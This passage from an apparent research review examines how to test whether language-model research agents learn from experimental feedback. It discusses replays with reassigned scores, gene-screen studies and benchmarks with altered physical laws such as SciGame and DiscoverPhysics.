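| Wider network with flips | 77.3% | 83.0% |

Flips lower accuracy by almost six points in both networks in the real history and raise it by the same amount in the reassigned history. An agent that reads its results should leave flips out of the next run when given the real history and include them when given the reassigned one. An agent working from memory would make the same proposal both times.

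Reassigning the existing scores is better than inventing new ones because it preserves the history's length, best score and spread of scores. Any systematic change in the agent's proposal must then come from which score is paired with which configuration.

A replay is the version of this control that takes the least computing time, and it measures whether feedback changes the agent's choices. The designer rebuilds the prompt from one logged decision, reassigns the scores and asks only for the next proposal, which requires a call to the model but no training. A designer with more computing time can instead measure whether feedback improves the agent's choices by reassigning the scores after every round of a whole run and comparing the final result with that of an ordinary run.

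### An agent that tunes a neural operator

*Prior or Feedback?*, by Chan and Mora Jimenez, reports the most careful use of replays on a machine learning task. Their agent adapted neural operators, which are networks trained to approximate physics simulations. Some of the networks had learned the advection equation, which describes a wave moving at a fixed speed, and others Burgers' equation, in which the wave also steepens and spreads out. The agent had to fine-tune each network for a new speed or viscosity, or for the other equation. Chan and Mora Jimenez ran each of the 12 tasks with three random seeds, for 36 runs in all.

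The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had 20 trials per run. In each trial it chose 12 settings, including the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update) and the rollout length (how many steps ahead the network has to predict during training). It drafted three configurations each time and ran the one closest to the other two. In all 36 runs, its best configuration had a lower test error than the best from random search. It also beat a standard tuner, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), in 35 of them.

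Part of this success came from the agent's prior knowledge. The agent made 36 first proposals, each before it had seen any score, and the median one had a lower error than 91.7% of the random configurations tried on the same task. Only two were worse than the typical random configuration.

To find out what shaped these first proposals, Chan and Mora Jimenez changed the equation shown in the prompt but not the task itself. When the prompt described advection instead of Burgers' equation, the median starting learning rate rose from 0.0005 to 0.001, whichever equation the network had to learn. The agent chose 0.001 in 80% of its proposals after reading about advection, 39% after reading about Burgers' equation and 40% with no description. The prior therefore depended on the task description, although the detectable effect was confined to this one setting.

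Measuring the effect of feedback requires some way to say how far apart two proposals are. Chan and Mora Jimenez use an action distance. They rescale each of the eight numeric settings to run from 0 to 1. For two configurations a and a′, the distance is then

d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (Σ |aⱼ − a′ⱼ| + m),

where the sum runs over the numeric settings and m is the number of the four categorical settings on which the configurations differ. Changing one categorical setting, such as the optimizer, gives a distance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Doubling the learning rate gives only about 0.008, because the permitted range covers three powers of ten and a doubling is a tenth of that range on a logarithmic scale.

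The replays covered the 18 runs in which the equation stayed the same and only the speed or viscosity changed. Chan and Mora Jimenez picked an early, a middle and a late decision from each run, reassigned the scores among the configurations and generated the next proposal five times. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, they also measured this variation with a comparison in which each score stayed with its own configuration but was rewritten in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2.

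Reassigning the scores moved the next proposal 0.085 further from the logged one than rewriting them did (95% interval 0.073 to 0.108), which is about the size of one categorical change. The difference was positive in all 18 runs. Rewriting the scores altered more characters than reassigning them did, but it had no more effect than repeating the original prompt. The agent was therefore not just reacting to a prompt that looked different.

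When Chan and Mora Jimenez moved each trial's training curves together with its final score, the effect was almost as large as when they moved only the scores, at 0.080 compared with repeating the prompt. This test addresses another possible explanation for the effect. The prompt contained both curves and scores, so moving only the scores would leave a good score next to the curves from a bad run, and an agent might respond to that contradiction instead of the scores.

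The response was uneven across settings. The table shows how often the new proposal differed from the logged one on each categorical setting.

| Setting | Original prompt repeated | Scores reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | 14.4% | 49.6% |
| Loss function | 15.9% | 40.4% |
| Learning-rate schedule | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| Optimizer | 6.3% | 7.8% |

Reassigning the scores barely changed the agent's choice of optimizer. The only options were Adam and AdamW, which are similar, so the agent may have had little reason to care which it used. It may also have used the same optimizer in nearly every trial, in which case reassigning the scores would hardly change what the history implied about optimizers, and even an agent that interpreted the history perfectly would not respond. The result therefore doesn't establish that the agent had a fixed belief about optimizers, like the belief about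 batch normalization that a counterfactual variant is meant to test.

The same problem arises with a target technique. If an agent has used batch normalization in every run so far, no reassignment can make batch normalization look bad. To test one technique this way, a designer has to choose decision points where the history contains runs both with and without it. The designer should also record whether the next proposal includes the technique. This is easy to do, and the distance alone can hide a change in that setting because it gives all 12 settings equal weight.

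These results come from one model and two fairly simple equations, but they are good evidence that a current model can use both a useful prior and its own results on a real machine learning task.

### Feedback on unfamiliar code

The agent's prior was good on the neural operator task. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the prior is likely to be poor. The agents in this study wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. After each attempt, one model read the outcome and recommended a fix or a further speed-up, and another wrote the next version. This cycle ran for up to five iterations.

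Redko and colleagues compared kernels that language models wrote in CUDA, a common language for graphics processors, with kernels they wrote in TVM IR, the internal format of the TVM compiler. TVM code is much rarer than CUDA in a large public collection of source code, and the models were less certain of each word when writing it. Over five iterations, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose in CUDA and fell in TVM IR. On the harder set of kernels at small input sizes, for example, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct kernels rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA and fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR.

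Redko and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback helps only when the model already knows the language well. But they point out that the two tasks also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole cause. In CUDA the agent had to translate a program from PyTorch, whereas in TVM IR it started from a working one, so it had more correct kernels to break when the next recommendation was to make them faster.

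Varying the input size gave a cleaner comparison, because the language stayed the same. One matrix multiplication had dimensions of 2,048, 8,192 and 4,096 in its standard version and 128, 512 and 256 in its small version. The TVM compiler's own tuner, MetaSchedule, contains no language model. It makes random changes to a kernel, uses the measurements so far to predict which versions will be fast, and times the most promising ones. At standard sizes, the agents' TVM kernels were about as fast as MetaSchedule's. At small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the agent's language model.

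A further experiment suggests why. Redko and colleagues asked two models to write CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, and in some prompts told them to pay attention to the size. The instruction had no measurable effect. In matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the kernels used one of just three values of the tuning parameters, and reusing the same values across sizes could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than the best setting. But the models wrote these kernels in a single attempt, without seeing any timings, so they were ignoring part of the task description rather than a measurement.

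None of these experiments altered the feedback. A model would produce the same falling curve whether it ignored the error messages or understood them but could not write valid TVM IR. Redko and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on pretrained knowledge than on feedback. Their results fit that conclusion, but a replay with reassigned error messages would test it much more directly.

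Repeated failures are a stronger sign that an agent is not using its history. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several tuning methods 24 hours to improve the training of a small language model. The methods tuned 14 hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Some combinations needed more memory than the processor had, so the run crashed within about 30 seconds.

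Two versions of LLAMBO, a tuner built around a language model, had the full list of earlier trials, including the crashes. Even so, 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, close to random search's 56%. Only 11% of TPE's trials did. Both versions used Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode turned off, so this is weak evidence about the best current agents. When Ferreira and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 edit the training code directly, only 5% of its trials ran out of memory, and its best results were about level with TPE's.

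### The dispute over choosing genes

Biologists were the first to argue at length over permuted feedback, because many of their experiments have the same form as hyperparameter search. A laboratory can switch off any of thousands of genes and wants to find the hits, the few genes that affect, say, how much of an immune protein a cell makes. It tests a batch, looks at the results and picks the next batch.

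Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a language model in *BioDiscoveryAgent*. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their agent did 21% better on average across six datasets than Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next experiments with a statistical model fitted to the results so far. The agent might have learned from each batch of results, or it might have started with a good list of genes from the scientific literature and worked through it.

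Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tried to find out whether results change an agent's next choice by running the same agent with real outcomes and with randomly permuted ones. The agent tested 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Dataset | Real feedback | Permuted feedback |
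|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

The agents did slightly better overall with permuted feedback, as did two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language model agents show no sensitivity to experimental feedback. Their results support only the narrower claim that feedback did not help these agents find more hits. They compared the number of hits, not the proposals, so the agents may have changed their choices in response to the results without choosing better. Measuring an action distance would have shown whether the feedback changed their choices.

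The small models also did poorly even with real feedback, so their results could not drop much without it. On three of the five datasets, Qwen2 found fewer hits with real feedback than Gupta and colleagues found by picking genes at random.

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and reached the opposite conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* Their data came from Cell Painting, which stains cells with dyes and measures how their appearance changes when a gene is switched off. The agent looked for genes that affected a particular measurement, such as the brightness of the nucleus. In each of ten rounds, it picked 100 genes from a library of about 8,000. The researchers ran each condition ten times on each of ten measurements.

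Random selection found an average of 11.0 hits. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 without feedback, 18.4 with permuted feedback and 29.3 with real feedback. A version that also kept a list of hypotheses and saw each gene's effects on other measurements found 31.4.

Wainrib and colleagues shuffled the labels within each batch, which changed few of them because only 1% to 2% of the genes were hits. In a batch with two hits among 100 genes, about 96 labels stay the same on average, but both hit labels nearly always end up on genes that had no effect. The agent then spent later rounds testing relatives of the wrong genes. On one measurement, it found 17.0 hits without feedback, 12.5 with shuffled feedback and 43.1 with real feedback.

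Comparing real feedback only with permuted feedback can also overstate the value of real feedback, because false results may harm the agent's performance. The gap between real and permuted feedback is 10.9 hits. Real results account for 8.9 of these when compared with no results, and the other 2.0 are the harm done by false results, though that part could be chance. To measure how much an agent gains from its experiments, a designer should therefore also run it with the results withheld.

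Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) used that simpler control on a much larger benchmark in *Biology-in-the-loop*. They collected 1,389 past gene screens and tested agents on 20 of the most recent. The agents always saw which genes they had already tried, but in the control runs they did not see which were hits. Every language model did worse without these hit labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 24.6% of all hits with the labels and 22.9% without them, and GLM-5.1 found 21.0% with them and 19.1% without.

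The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues | Edwards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested with altered feedback | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 |
| Control | Outcomes permuted | Hit labels permuted within each batch, or no feedback | Hit labels withheld |
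| Experiments | 5 rounds of 128 genes | 10 rounds of 100 genes | 10 rounds of 100 genes |
| Data | 5 gene screens | 10 measurements from one imaging dataset | 20 gene screens |
| Gain from real feedback | None visible | 44% more hits than with no feedback | 7% more hits for Gemini and 10% more for GLM |

How much feedback helps the agent depends on the model. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent in Wainrib and colleagues' experiment found 21.8 hits with feedback and 20.1 without, which is not a significant difference. About 45% of the genes it proposed after seeing feedback were not in the library, and the software replaced them with random ones. With Sonnet 4.6, this share fell to 9%. The older model may therefore have interpreted its results correctly but failed to act on them because it lost track of which genes it could test. The newer model may also have more biological knowledge,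 so the cause of the improvement is not established.

The data also matter, because genes that work together in one protein complex often have similar effects in Cell Painting, so one hit is a strong clue to others. The software also listed the most common name prefixes among the hits, and the prompt told the agent to try genes with similar names. The software therefore did some of the pattern-finding, which may also partly explain why Wainrib and colleagues found a much larger gain than Edwards and colleagues. This doesn't bias the comparison with permuted feedback, which used the same approach.

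Capable recent language models can learn from experimental feedback, despite earlier claims that language models cannot. How much they learn is less clear, and it may be well below what they could learn from the results. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose the next genes to test based on the results so far. When Gemini chose the first three batches and this network chose the other seven, they found 27.7% of the hits, compared with 24.6% when Gemini chose all ten. Some of that improvement comes from patterns the network had learned from earlier screens, but the network also gained much more from feedback than the language models did.

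Neither group reran Gupta and colleagues' exact comparison with a newer model. Rerunning it would be an inexpensive way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the data.

### Early leads that come from a default configuration

In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an agent's early lead came from neither its prior nor its feedback. They had Claude Haiku choose models and hyperparameters for eight tabular datasets and compared it with standard tuning methods. After one evaluation, the agent's average accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search and 86.7% for TPE.

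Haiku had not yet proposed anything at this point, although this looks like the strong first proposal in the neural operator experiments. Like earlier systems of this kind, the software first scored a fixed default configuration, an ordinary random forest with 100 decision trees, before calling the model. The starting accuracy was practically identical for all seven language models that Rodrigues and colleagues tried.

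Haiku's own proposals then raised accuracy on the tuning data by 0.40 percentage points over the full budget of 12 evaluations, but made no difference on the held-out test data. Compared with random search started from the same default, Haiku was 0.20 points ahead after two evaluations, no longer ahead after five, and 0.37 points behind after 12.

Staying close to the default hurt accuracy on one dataset, vehicle. Random search reached 82.4% test accuracy there, but Haiku got 73.3%, about the same as the default, and a longer run with 40 evaluations didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max moved away from the default and reached 82.0%, while GPT-5-chat got 75.1%. With only one such dataset, it's hard to say why some models moved away from the default and others didn't.

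Chan and Mora Jimenez avoided this problem because their agent had no default and made its own first proposal, but research agents usually start from existing code. If the starting script already contains batch normalization, an agent may keep it simply because it was there, without recalling any paper. The hand-sign task avoids this by leaving flips out of the starting code. A designer should also compare the agent with a simple search that starts from the same script, as Rodrigues and colleagues did.

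*AgentHPOBench* (2026) describes a setting closer to everyday machine learning research, in which agents tune experiments from real research projects. After each run, the agent reads the logs and metrics and picks new values from a fixed list of options. A separate program checks the configuration, runs it and returns the results. Chan and Mora Jimenez cite *AgentHPOBench* in connection with withholding feedback, which is easy to do in this setting. The designer runs the same agent from the same starting configuration, with and without access to the logs and metrics. The starting configuration and whatever the model remembers help equally in both conditions, so the average difference between the conditions measures what the results contributed.

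### Responding to feedback and responding correctly

An agent can respond to permuted feedback and still learn the wrong thing from it. For example, an agent that misread accuracy as error would always move towards its worst configuration, but its action distance would be large because its proposals would change whenever the scores did. Chan and Mora Jimenez say that their replays do not show that the agent's response was rational or that it improved the final result.

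A more realistic example is an agent that makes a small change to its best-scoring configuration. Redko and colleagues saw this habit when they asked models to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They gave the models ten random points with their values and asked for five more, and the next proposal was always closer to the best point so far than to any other. With ten configurations, randomly permuting the scores gives the best score to a different configuration nine times out of ten, so this agent's next choice would nearly always change. Yet if its best run combined flips with a wider network, it would keep the flips without checking whether they had helped.

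An agent that doesn't respond to a change in its results isn't always at fault. Suppose the four accuracies in the hand-sign history had been 80.1%, 80.3%, 79.9% and 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds. The differences would then be noise, and a good researcher would propose much the same thing however the scores were arranged. Replays are therefore informative only at decision points where the scores differ by clearly more than the noise.

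Random permutations also tend to produce histories with no clear lesson. There are 24 ways to assign the four scores in the opening example. Only four give the two runs with flips the highest single-network scores, 80.1% and 83.0%, which fully reverses the average effect. In eight others, the average effect of flips is close to zero. The designer can tell that the agent's next proposal has changed, but often can't say what it should have been.

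The designer can improve this test by choosing the reassignment deliberately. Swapping the scores within each matched pair of runs, as in the opening table, turns evidence against flips into evidence for them. The designer can then record whether the agent's choice moves in the right direction, as well as how far. This still takes much less work than building a new task, because it needs only a log and a few calls to the model.

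The swapped scores are false, though, and if the agent trains the network again, the real accuracy will contradict the history. A replay therefore has to stop after one proposal, so it cannot show whether the agent would have run a sensible follow-up experiment and then changed its mind. Wainrib and colleagues' full runs come closer to testing this. Real feedback led to more hits, so the agent's response to it must have been useful on average. But an average over thousands of genes doesn't show whether the agent would give up a particular belief it held strongly.

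A reversed task can test whether experimental results change the agent's next choice. Its results are real, the agent can repeat any run, and the designer knows in advance which answer the data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy therefore requires the right answer on reversed data, not just a different one. How quickly the agent should change its mind still depends on how much weight its prior deserves.

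Even after the designer has built a reversed task, replays can help explain why an agent fails it. Suppose an agent keeps using flips on the reversed hand-sign task, and its log contains clear comparisons with and without them. The designer can swap the scores within each pair and replay the agent's next decision. If the agent changes its other settings but proposes flips with both the original and the swapped scores, it is reading its results but ignoring what they show about flips. If nothing changes, the problem is more general, and the agent would probably have ignored bad results for an obscure technique too.

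## What tests with altered scientific laws show about design

Tests with altered scientific laws are the most developed of the tests similar to the counterfactual variant. An agent that has learned physics from textbooks expects the force between two charges to be inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but a simulator can make it inversely proportional to the distance. The agent's experiments then contradict a strong prior, as they do on the reversed hand-sign task. A simulated measurement also takes almost no compute, so researchers can run thousands of attempts where a designer of machine learning tasks might manage a hundred.

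### Two worlds behind one interface

*SciGame*, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 44 families of tasks. Twenty use classical laws, such as Ohm's law, and 24 use laws from recent papers. Each family has two simulators, one that follows the original law and one that follows an altered version. Both accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of measurement.

A pendulum's period normally depends on its length but not on the mass of its bob. One change makes the period proportional to the fourth root of the mass, so a bob 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to swing. Other listed changes include a nonlinear transformation and an interaction between length and mass.

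Most of the recent laws have simpler changes. For example, the mineral davemaoite changes its crystal structure at a temperature of 533 + 2.4P kelvin, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The altered law bends this straight line but keeps the same temperatures at its ends, 36 and 124 gigapascals, so an agent that measured only at those two pressures could not tell which law applied. At 80 gigapascals, the original law gives 725 kelvin and the altered one about 672.

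Zhao and colleagues checked that measurements can distinguish the two worlds by testing each world's true equation on data from the other, and every equation failed. A designer of machine learning tasks can run the same cross-test by trying each version's best training script on the other version. On the hand signs, the script with flips should beat the script without them on the original version and clearly lose to it on the reversed one. The cross-test does not show that an agent will have enough data to notice the difference, because the true equations failed on a full set of test inputs and an agent may see only a few.

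An agent in *SciGame* works under one of three protocols. It gets no observations, a preset batch of four, or the chance to choose its own experiments one at a time. In open discovery, it has to find the law without any suggestions. In the candidate-guided setting, it receives a formula that combines the original law g and the altered law g′:

G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x).

The hidden value of s is always 0 or 1, so the agent only has to work out which law applies and write it down.

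Zhao and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The loose standard required every prediction on hidden test inputs to fall within a set tolerance, and the strict standard also required the exact formula. They tested nine models, five of them from OpenAI, three times on each task.

### How much of the drop comes from familiar laws

Zhao and colleagues report that when models had four preset observations and no candidates, altering the law reduced average exact recovery from 58.6% to 0% for historical laws and from 21.3% to 8.9% for recent ones. However, their results for the nine models average 52.4% and 0% for historical laws and 17.0% and 8.6% for recent ones. The table uses these recalculated averages.

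| Laws and setting | Exact formula, original | Exact formula, altered | Accurate predictions, original | Accurate predictions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, no candidates | 52.4% | 0% | 83.5% | 13.7% |
| Recent, no candidates | 17.0% | 8.6% | 52.5% | 25.8% |
| Historical, candidates supplied | 83.0% | 58.9% | 89.3% | 64.3% |
| Recent, candidates supplied | 42.1% | 33.2% | 57.1% | 45.1% |

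Zhao and colleagues suspect that familiar laws interfere with finding the altered ones, but memory can also produce the same gap without interference, because it helps only with the original laws. With no observations at all, the nine models wrote down the exact historical law in 30.0% of attempts, so memory alone could account for more than half of their success on the originals. To show interference, a researcher would have to show that the models did worse on the altered laws than they would have with no expectations.

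No model produced the exact formula for any of the recent laws without data, so these laws offer a rough check on the effect of memorization. Models recovered the exact law half as often when it was altered. A memorized formula can hardly explain this drop, though models may have general expectations, such as a preference for straight lines. The altered laws were probably harder to work out from four observations.

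Supplying the candidates removes most of that difficulty. With four measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the exact law in 98.3% of attempts on the originals and 96.7% on the altered versions. Without measurements, it was right in 93.3% of attempts on the originals and 1.7% on the altered versions, so it began with a strong expectation of the historical law that the measurements almost always overturned. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also met the loose standard in every attempt on both versions.

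Weaker models did not do nearly as well. DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 96.7% to 58.3% under the loose standard, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 95.0% to 45.0%. These drops are the best evidence in *SciGame* that models can favor familiar laws over data, since the model was shown both formulas. But a model that could not do the arithmetic might default to the familiar formula and appear to have ignored the measurements. The altered formulas are also longer, so they are easier to get wrong when writing them down.

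The strongest models also did much better when they could choose their own experiments. On altered historical laws without candidates, GPT-6 Astra's rate of accurate predictions rose from 20.0% to 95.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 18.3% to 85.0%. Yet GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in only 1.7% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit a polynomial to the data, which can predict well even though its form differs from the true law's. On recent laws, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 19.4% of attempts for the originals and 16.7% for the altered versions, so the gap between original and altered laws almost disappeared.

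The 0% therefore mostly reflects too few observations and a demand for exact formulas, at least for the strongest models. Designers of machine learning tasks should likewise score whether an agent follows the evidence separately from whether it can explain it. An agent that leaves out flips after seeing them hurt results has followed the evidence, even if it never works out that two of the signs are mirror images.

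### Preset and self-chosen experiments

The gains from self-chosen experiments came partly from having more data. The preset batch held four observations, while an agent choosing its own experiments could continue until it was confident. Successful attempts on altered recent laws mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments. With a limit of eight, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions for 65.3% of these laws from preset observations and 30.6% from its own experiments. This comparison slightly understates how well self-chosen experiments work, because an attempt counts only if the agent has already decided to stop and submit.

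Some weaker models did worse when they ran their own experiments, even without a limit. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's share of accurate predictions on altered historical laws fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. The rules may explain part of this, because an agent can submit only when its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a threshold, and breaking this rule counts as failure however good the predictions are.

The rules may also have helped the strong models. Before every experiment, an agent must state at least two hypotheses and predict the result under each. The prompt also includes a warning that the world may differ from familiar laws. An agent training an image classifier normally gets neither form of help, so a designer who wants to measure its ordinary behavior should leave both out.

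Preset results would still be useful in a machine learning test. The designer could give the agent a table of finished training runs, with and without flips, and ask which script to submit. Unlike the permuted scores in a replay, these results would be real. If an agent chose correctly from the table but kept flips when it ran its own experiments, it probably never compared runs with and without them, rather than misreading the comparison.

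*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an agent can avoid finding contrary evidence without ignoring any it already has. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible masses or forces that change over time. An agent places test particles, watches how they move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. In one world, the force between two particles reverses direction periodically.

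Claude Opus 4.7 attempted this world twice with the same instructions but different random seeds. In one attempt, it noticed that the velocities oscillated, measured over longer times and found that the force changed over time. In the other, it guessed from the early motion that the force was constant in time and fell as 1/r. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, at which the oscillation was undetectable, so nothing it measured contradicted its guess, and it confidently submitted the wrong law. Similarly, an agent that adds flips in its first run and keeps them in every later run gets no results that contradict its guess that flips help.

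Wiemann and colleagues tested how much an agent gains from choosing its experiments by also having the software place the particles at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own choices, but the open-source models did about equally well either way. Opus 4.7 kept improving up to the limit of 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's explanations hardly improved after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's parameters.

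### When good predictions hide a wrong law

An attempt at a *DiscoverPhysics* world passes only if its predictions have an error below 10% and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model grades the explanation using human-written criteria. Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, although its predictions were more accurate overall.

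In one world, the force weakens with distance more slowly than an inverse-square law, but Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. Its predictions passed easily, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, while its explanation received only half marks. The two laws evidently gave predictions too similar to tell apart on the test particles. Zhao and colleagues' cross-test is meant to catch this problem before any agent runs. If a wrong but familiar answer passes, the designer has to change the test data or rely on the explanation.

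Judging agents by their explanations is also unreliable, because an agent can write a good explanation and still fail. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on altered recent laws in *SciGame*, it scored 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations but found the exact law in 1.4% of attempts. Explanations earn credit for describing how the inputs affect the result, so a partly correct one can score well. GPT-6 Astra graded these explanations and was also one of the models tested, which is another reason to prefer a measured outcome where there is one.

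*DiscoverPhysics* does not pair each world with an equally hard ordinary version, so a failure could come from the strange physics or from the task's general difficulty. The strongest models did poorly on one world with a plain inverse-square attraction, so strange physics cannot be the only cause. The prompt warns agents to expect unfamiliar laws, so they may have looked for something more exotic.

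### Difficulty and noise

Some laws are harder to find simply because they are more complicated. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies this complexity. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics, with 27 tasks in each, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). Each set of 27 combines three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. The agent may meet the law alone or inside a larger system that also contains known equations. In one altered law, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2.

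Zheng and colleagues found that success fell steeply as the surrounding system became more complex. According to Wiemann and colleagues' summary of the results, leading models reached roughly 30% accuracy on the complex tasks, and minimal noise halved performance. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better. The design is still useful because it lets a researcher see whether failure increases with difficulty while the law remains equally unfamiliar. For the hand signs, the designer could keep the same pair of mirror-image signs and vary the number of other components in the starting code.

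The sensitivity to noise is a reason for caution about *SciGame*'s results, because its simulators are noiseless. They round each measurement to a fixed resolution and return the same value every time. When given the candidate laws, GPT-6 Astra could identify the right recent law after a single measurement in more than 95% of attempts, in both worlds. Comparing one training run with flips to one without would be this decisive only if the harm from flips were far larger than the variation between seeds.

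Noise also tests whether an agent can handle unreliable results. *DiscoverPhysics* normally adds 5% noise to the positions. In a separate test on a world with 26 particles, Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well with 50% noise. It noticed that identical experiments gave very different results, and planned to run longer experiments and average over repeated trials. In a world with only two particles, explanations became much worse once the noise exceeded 20%. A machine learning agent also needs to repeat runs, but a test without noise gives it no reason to do so.

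Zheng and colleagues also found that a code interpreter could make stronger models do worse, because the models stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that was good enough. A machine learning agent cannot work without code, but the designer can check whether it also stops too early by recording how many experiments it runs after its first improvement.

### Noticing a problem without a hint

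The agents in *SciGame* and *DiscoverPhysics* are told to look for a law and warned that it may be unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out both the instruction and the warning. Their framework, LongChang, puts an agent in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asks it to explore freely and report what it learns. Each of 14 scenes has one altered physical law, and a fifteenth scene has ordinary physics and serves as a control.

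A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly and the agent's experiments support its claims. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs on the altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none. Most of GPT-6 Astra's reports failed because they were incomplete. Its experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of runs, but it stated the full law in only 19.0%. In one scene, it found that the red balls it tested attracted each other but did not establish how the force depended on distance.

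Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem. It stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. A grader that looked only at final answers would have rated the two models about equally, which is another reason to check an agent's report about flips against its log.

Two runs in the same scene show that an agent can see an anomaly without investigating it. In the scene, a force pushes a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object suspends the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned collision test, and measured how long the force took to resume. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan. Neither agent had been told to investigate surprises, and the same is true of an agent told only to raise accuracy.

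When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an explicit task and a clue about each scene, it made discoveries in 12 of 42 runs (28.6%) instead of seven of 42, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger budget did not help, because the agent stopped after about 40 turns whether its limit was 100 or 500, sometimes with questions still open. A designer should therefore check how much of the budget agents use, since an agent that stops early won't use the spare runs that could reveal the technique's harm.

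In the control scene, where no law was altered, Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36.1% of the reports because they claimed that a law had been altered or gave unsupported explanations of ordinary behavior. DeepSeek's model, for example, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it after the same push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so it may have been moving faster when it was pushed on the grey tile. Testing agents on the original version of a machine learning task, where the famous technique works, similarly reveals any that distrust every famous technique.

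The altered scenes also became much harder when they contained more than one condition. Language models created three new scenes from two that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes solved, for instance by adding a second altered law. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 33.3% and 66.7% of its runs on the two original scenes, but none on the new ones. These percentages come from only three runs per scene, but they give designers another reason to change one thing at a time.

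### Measuring memory task by task

A designer can also measure how well models remember each law and check whether memory predicts failure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports such a test on 118 problems from six disciplines. Fourteen models first tried to write each published formula from a description of the variables, without seeing any data. All 14 succeeded on 11 problems, only some succeeded on 61, and none succeeded on 46.

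The models then ran experiments in simulators whose hidden laws were modified versions of the published formulas. In one problem, the published law describes how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake, and the modified law adds a term for energy lost as the waves travel. The simulators' results include noise modeled on the real data for each problem.

| Published formula | Models found at least the published form | Models found the full modified law |
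|---|---|---|
| Remembered by every model | 92% | 12–13% |
| Remembered by no model | 61% | 12–13% |

Models found about the same share of the full laws on problems where they all remembered the published formula as on problems where none did, which is evidence against strong interference from memory. However, remembering the formula also gave them a head start, because the modified law was usually that formula with something added, and this could have hidden some interference. Among attempts that reached at least the published form, about one in seven found the full law when every model remembered the formula, compared with about one in five when none did. This may mean that models stop too soon when they reach a formula they recognize, but with only 11 problems in the first group, the difference could also come from the problems themselves.

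All 14 models stopped at the familiar answer for the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. They recovered the published form, but none found the full modified law. Overall, the best model, GPT-6, recovered 42% of the full laws. It recovered 39% of those whose published form no model remembered, so it was doing more than reciting.

The same approach would work for a set of machine learning variants. The designer could use prior-only runs to measure how strongly an agent expects each technique to help, then check whether it is less likely to drop the ones it strongly expects to help, when all do equal harm. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos et al., 2025) takes a more direct approach by controlling how much prior knowledge the agent receives about each physics problem. Prior knowledge is harder to control for batch normalization, because an agent can recognize the technique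 from its code.

### From equations to training runs

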